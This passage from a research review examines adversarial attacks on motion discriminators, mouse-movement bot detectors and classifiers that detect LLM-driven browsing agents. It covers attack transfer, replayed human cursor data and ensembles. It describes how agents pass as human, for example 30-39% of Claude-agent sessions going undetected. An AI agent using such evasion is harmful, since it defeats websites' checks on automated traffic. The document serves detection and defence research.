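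Both 2021 studies left NTU, a popular dataset, out of their tests with people because its recordings already jitter. In a preliminary study for *BASAR*, people found it hard to tell which of these noisy motions had been attacked. The researchers used cleaner recordings from HDM05 instead. A discriminator trained on jittery recordings could also miss these attacks, because it has learned to classify jittery motion as human.

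### An attack without visible jitter

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argue that older attacks are easy to see on clean recordings because they add something like noise. Their attack uses a diffusion model trained on recordings to shift a motion toward a different action label while keeping it close to the kinds of motion in the data. It uses the classifier only to check when the predicted label has changed.

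They tested the attack on four recent classifiers, each defended by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input to reduce the effect of an attacker's changes. The table compares the new attack with SMART and with I-FGSM, an older general-purpose attack that follows the classifier's gradient. The last three rows give Chang and colleagues' new measure of naturalness, where lower values are better.

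| | 100STYLE | HDM05 | NTU60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, new attack | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Success, SMART | 34% | 73% | 68% |
| Success, I-FGSM | 79% | 90% | 95% |
| Naturalness, new attack | 16 | 184 | 396 |
| Naturalness, SMART | 111 | 992 | 404 |
| Naturalness, I-FGSM | 169 | 1,285 | 399 |

The new attack produced clearly more natural motion than the two older attacks on the two cleaner datasets. On NTU60 all three were almost equally natural, because the noise in the recordings was much larger than anything the attacks added. Against one classifier on 100STYLE, both older attacks caused less foot skating than the new one, and SMART changed bone lengths less.

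The measure itself is

naturalness = (1/T) ∫ (d⁴J/dt⁴) dt,

where J is a joint's position and T is the length of the clip. Chang and colleagues justify it by the smoothness of muscle activation in natural movement. As printed, the formula has a flaw. Integrating a fourth derivative gives the change in the third derivative between the start and end of the clip, so a figure that shook violently in the middle could score zero. The program presumably averages the size of the derivative, ignoring its sign.

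A fourth derivative is very sensitive to jitter. An arm that swings smoothly through 30 centimetres either side of centre once a second has a fourth derivative that peaks at about 470 m/s⁴. At 30 frames per second, a one-millimetre error in a single frame adds a peak of about 4,900 m/s⁴. The measure is therefore good at detecting the fault that the new attack was designed to avoid. It is of little use for detecting motion that is smooth but wrong, and a figure that stands perfectly still gets the best possible score.

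Chang and colleagues describe the measure as aligned with human perception, but they do not correlate it with people's ratings. In their user study, volunteers saw batches of original and attacked motions and picked the ones they thought had been attacked. Chang and colleagues report that their own attack was the hardest to notice. They do not state in the text how many volunteers took part or how often the volunteers were right, so readers cannot judge how strong this result is.

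The study also doesn't test whether people still see the original action, which the older deceitfulness test could measure. The attack pushes each motion toward another label, and the classes in 100STYLE are 100 styles of movement, some of which may differ only slightly. If an attacked motion ends up looking like another style, the new label is correct. Some of the attacks counted in the 100% success rate might therefore have changed the style of the motion rather than fooled the classifier. Researchers could find out how many by showing people the attacked motions with both labels.

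### From action labels to human origin

None of these attacks targeted a discriminator that tells human from synthetic motion, so how far the results apply to such discriminators can only be inferred. The basic vulnerability should carry over, because these discriminators are also neural networks and often take joint positions as input. For example, MotionCritic's score changes steeply when a little noise is added to natural motion.

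Fooling a discriminator may not show that its score is a bad measure of naturalness. When an action classifier gives a slightly altered kick a new label, it has made a mistake, because the motion is still a kick. But when an altered synthetic walk starts to score as human, the walk may really have moved closer to human walking. The score is then wrong about the walk's origin but right about its naturalness. An attack that stays close to recorded motion, as Chang and colleagues' does, would tend to have this effect. Older, noisier attacks would be better evidence of a misleading score, since people could see the motion get worse while the score rose.

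The risk also depends on how directly the attacker controls the joints. A text-to-motion generator outputs joint positions, so in principle it can learn any pattern of millimetre shifts. A policy in a physics simulator can move the joints only by applying forces to a body with mass, which rules out many such patterns, and a real robot is even more restricted. Training the discriminator alongside the generator also reduces the risk, so the risk is highest when a frozen discriminator scores a generator's direct output.

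### BeCAPTCHA-Mouse

Websites try to tell people from bots, programs that browse automatically, partly by how the mouse cursor moves. Unlike the attackers in a laboratory study, a bot's operator has something to gain and can respond to being caught.

Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, built a detector that analyses the movement between two clicks. It treats the cursor's speed as a sum of overlapping strokes, each of which follows a lognormal curve:

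|v(t)| = D / (σ√(2π)(t − t₀)) × exp(−(ln(t − t₀) − μ)² / (2σ²)).

D is the distance the stroke covers, t₀ is its starting time, and μ and σ describe its delay and spread in time. Two more parameters give the direction at the start and end of the stroke. For each of the six parameters, the program computes the maximum, minimum and mean in each half of the movement, which makes 36 features. The number of strokes is the 37th feature. People tend to begin with large strokes and finish with small corrections near the button, so the two halves usually differ.

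The human data come from 58 users who repeatedly clicked eight buttons in a fixed order. Acien and colleagues used about 5,000 of these movements and generated 10,000 synthetic ones, half from simple mathematical curves and half from a GAN. The GAN's movements looked very realistic to the researchers, but, as with the checkerboard in GAN images, a classifier detected a difference that people did not see. Using the 37 features and six simpler measures, such as duration and average speed, it separated the GAN's movements from human ones with 99.7% accuracy, higher than for most of the simple curves.

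The next table shows accuracy with and without synthetic movements in the training data.

| Features | Trained on people only | Trained on people and synthetic movements |
|---|---|---|
| Six simple measures | 66.3% | 96.6% |
| 37 stroke features | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Both | 59.9% | 98.2% |

The difference is large, but the comparison changed two things at once, and some of the gap may come from the method. The detector in the left column used a one-class method, which learns the range of human movement without counterexamples, while the other learned to separate known classes. The extra features helped only when the training data included synthetic movements. Without synthetic movements in the training data, the larger feature set gave the lowest accuracy.

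The detector in the right-hand column was trained on every kind of synthetic movement in the test, so its results do not show how it would handle a new bot. Acien and colleagues came closer to testing this in another experiment. They trained four GANs with discriminators of different sizes, then tested the discriminators on the simple curves, which were not in any discriminator's training data.

| Units in the discriminator's two layers | Accuracy on GAN movements | Accuracy on unfamiliar curves |
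|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| 64 and 32 | 99.9% | 74.0% |
| 32 and 16 | 99.7% | 81.4% |
| 16 and 8 | 56.2% | 56.8% |

A network with the same architecture as the largest discriminator reached 98.2% accuracy on the curves when trained on them, so leaving them out of training lowered accuracy by at least eight percentage points. The discriminator with the highest accuracy on GAN movements, 99.9%, reached only 74.0% on the curves. Accuracy on familiar generators did not reliably predict accuracy on a new one. Acien and colleagues conclude that larger discriminators generalise better, but they report only one network of each size, and the second largest did worse than the third largest.

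### Browsing agents as unfamiliar generators

Detectors now also have to identify AI browsing agents, which use a language model to operate a web browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven of these agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum on a specially built website. Their classifier used 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse movement and had an F1 score of 0.9994, so it almost never confused the agents with people or with each other. In a case study, the commercial service Cloudflare detected only one of the seven agents.

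The F1 score of 0.9994 shows how well the classifier performed on seven agents that were all in its training data. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people, and *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) describes a step toward such agents, a model that learns from observed cursor movements to generate new ones. The score doesn't show how well the classifier would perform on movement from that kind of model.

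Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested detectors built to separate people from conventional bots on 1,025 sessions by an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude. The share of agent sessions that passed as human depended heavily on the type of classifier:

| Classifier | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a transformer | 34.5% |
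| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

XGBoost detected the agent by relying on features that happened to be missing from the agent's sessions, and the researchers call this detection brittle. When they added a third class for agents, all the classifiers they tried identified every agent correctly.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the original failures to having only two labels. A simpler explanation is that the two-class detectors had apparently never been trained on agents. Retraining them with the agents labelled "bot" would show whether the third label or the extra data caused the improvement.

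There was also a likely shortcut to perfect detection, because a classifier could separate the human sessions from the agent's by task or recording method. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. The agent filled in forms, read pages and dragged objects, and the researchers recorded it with their own software. Wang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because people and agents did the same tasks on the same site.

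Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of features that would detect every agent. One feature was enough, but only because the classifier then labelled every session "agent". With three classes of equal size, that gives a perfect detection rate and a precision of one third.

### Replayed human recordings

A bot can replay a movement that a person once made. Because the movement is human, its naturalness score should be high, but that score cannot show whether a person or a bot is controlling the cursor now.

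A bot can replay movements drawn at random from a large, representative collection of human recordings. Even an ideal discriminator can then do no better than chance, because the movements themselves are human.

Detecting a replay requires information beyond the movement itself. A person almost never repeats a movement exactly, so a website that stores earlier sessions can look for duplicates. A website can also check whether the movement fits its context. A recorded movement toward a button in one corner does not fit when the button is somewhere else, but a discriminator that receives only the movement cannot detect the mismatch. In the 58-user dataset, the buttons always appeared in the same order, so a replay would have fitted the task.

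Choudhary and colleagues included 524 agent sessions that replayed human cursor data, and their three-class detectors caught all of them. According to the paper, the detectors relied on traces that browser-automation software leaves in the event record. Detecting these traces is useful for security, at least until the software changes, but it doesn't show that the replayed movement differed from a person's. A score based on them would be useless as a measure of naturalness because it would reject human movement.

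The humanoid detector in *I-Robot* could face a milder version of this problem, because a robot copying a recorded person must still use its own body.

### What the attacker can observe

Attackers differ in how much they learn from the classifier. An attacker with access to the gradients can calculate at once how changing each of the clip's 4,140 coordinates would affect the score. One who sees only scores would need thousands of trials to measure these effects one coordinate at a time, although they can be estimated with fewer. One who sees only decisions learns less from each trial, because a tiny change rarely turns "synthetic" into "human".

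The cases in earlier sections differ in how much access they give to the discriminator. MDM was tuned with access to MotionCritic's gradients. A policy trained with AMP receives only scores, but for 100 to 300 million samples, so the limited access does little to protect the discriminator. A bot's operator usually learns only whether the website let the bot through, and the website can limit the number of attempts.

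Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, note that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on a substitute model and use it on one whose parameters are secret.

Chang and colleagues measured this for action recognition on 100STYLE. In the exposed condition, the first four attacks in the table could use the target's gradients, while the new attack used only its decisions. In the hidden condition, the first four ran on other classifiers, and the new attack got no feedback until it had finished.

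| Attack | Success, target exposed | Success, target hidden |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 79% | 42% |
| MI-FGSM | 79% | 45% |
| MIG | 69% | 65% |
| SMART | 34% | 42% |
| New attack | 100% | 97% |

Hiding the classifier almost halved the success of I-FGSM but hardly affected MIG. SMART did better against hidden classifiers than exposed ones, probably because the random noise in the defence made the target's gradients misleading. The defence had looked stronger than it was because SMART did not account for the noise. When Chang and colleagues adapted SMART to do so, its success against one exposed classifier rose from 43% to 81%, although the motion became much less natural.

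The new attack achieved its 97% success rate using a diffusion model trained on the same dataset and labels as the hidden classifiers. Someone attacking a commercial detector would rarely know that much about its training data, so keeping a detector secret may still help protect it.

### Retraining, ensembles and hidden detectors

Retraining has the best evidence behind it, but only for generators that the defender already knows about. Acien and colleagues' detectors became accurate once they were trained on examples of each kind of synthetic movement, and Choudhary and colleagues' detectors did once they were trained on examples of the agent. Neither study shows that retraining on one generator protects against the next. The defender also has to identify some of the new generator's sessions before training on them. If undetected bot sessions are labelled human in the training data, retraining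 makes detection worse, because an ideal discriminator would give a score of 1, meaning certainly human, to any movement that appears only in those sessions. Retraining cannot help a detector catch replayed human movement if the movement is its only input.

An ensemble combines several classifiers, in the hope that an attacker cannot fool them all. The benefit depends on how well attacks transfer between the classifiers. Suppose an attack must fool three classifiers and fools each one 40% of the time. It succeeds 6.4% of the time if the classifiers fail independently, but 40% of the time if any input that fools one also fools the others.

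The direct evidence on ensembles comes from image classifiers and is mixed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) found that training an ensemble's members to differ greatly reduced the transfer of attacks between them. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported that one step in that direction raised the ensemble's accuracy under attack only from 43.3% to 45.5%, and concluded that reducing transfer is not enough. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao and Fang, 2020) studied ensembles whose members each receive a differently transformed image. The gain in robustness was limited and came mainly from transformations that discard information. Adding more members brought no further gain.

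For movement, results from the four two-class detectors of browsing agents suggest that combining different detectors can help. Three of them missed 30% to 39% of the agent's sessions and XGBoost missed none, so flagging a session whenever any detector flagged it would have caught every one. But this rule would also raise every false alarm that any of the detectors raised, and it would have depended entirely on XGBoost, which the researchers considered brittle. Detectors that receive different information, such as movement, context and past sessions, should be harder to fool all at once than several networks trained on the same features.

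Commercial bot detectors rely partly on secrecy. According to *Balancing Security and Privacy*, their makers do not publish the full list of attributes they collect, so that bots cannot alter those attributes to match an ordinary user's. The results for action recognition suggest that hiding a classifier hinders some attacks considerably and others very little. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a detector works. Wang and colleagues had to send their seven agents through Cloudflare to find out how it handled them, and could not tell from the outcome alone whether the service had failed to recognise the six that got through or had chosen to admit them.

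Keeping a discriminator secret is easier to justify when its purpose is to measure naturalness, but it soon stops being an independent test. If developers use it to choose among a hundred versions of a generator, they will tend to favor versions it scores too highly, even if no version was trained on its score. They would need another unused discriminator, or people, to judge the version they chose.
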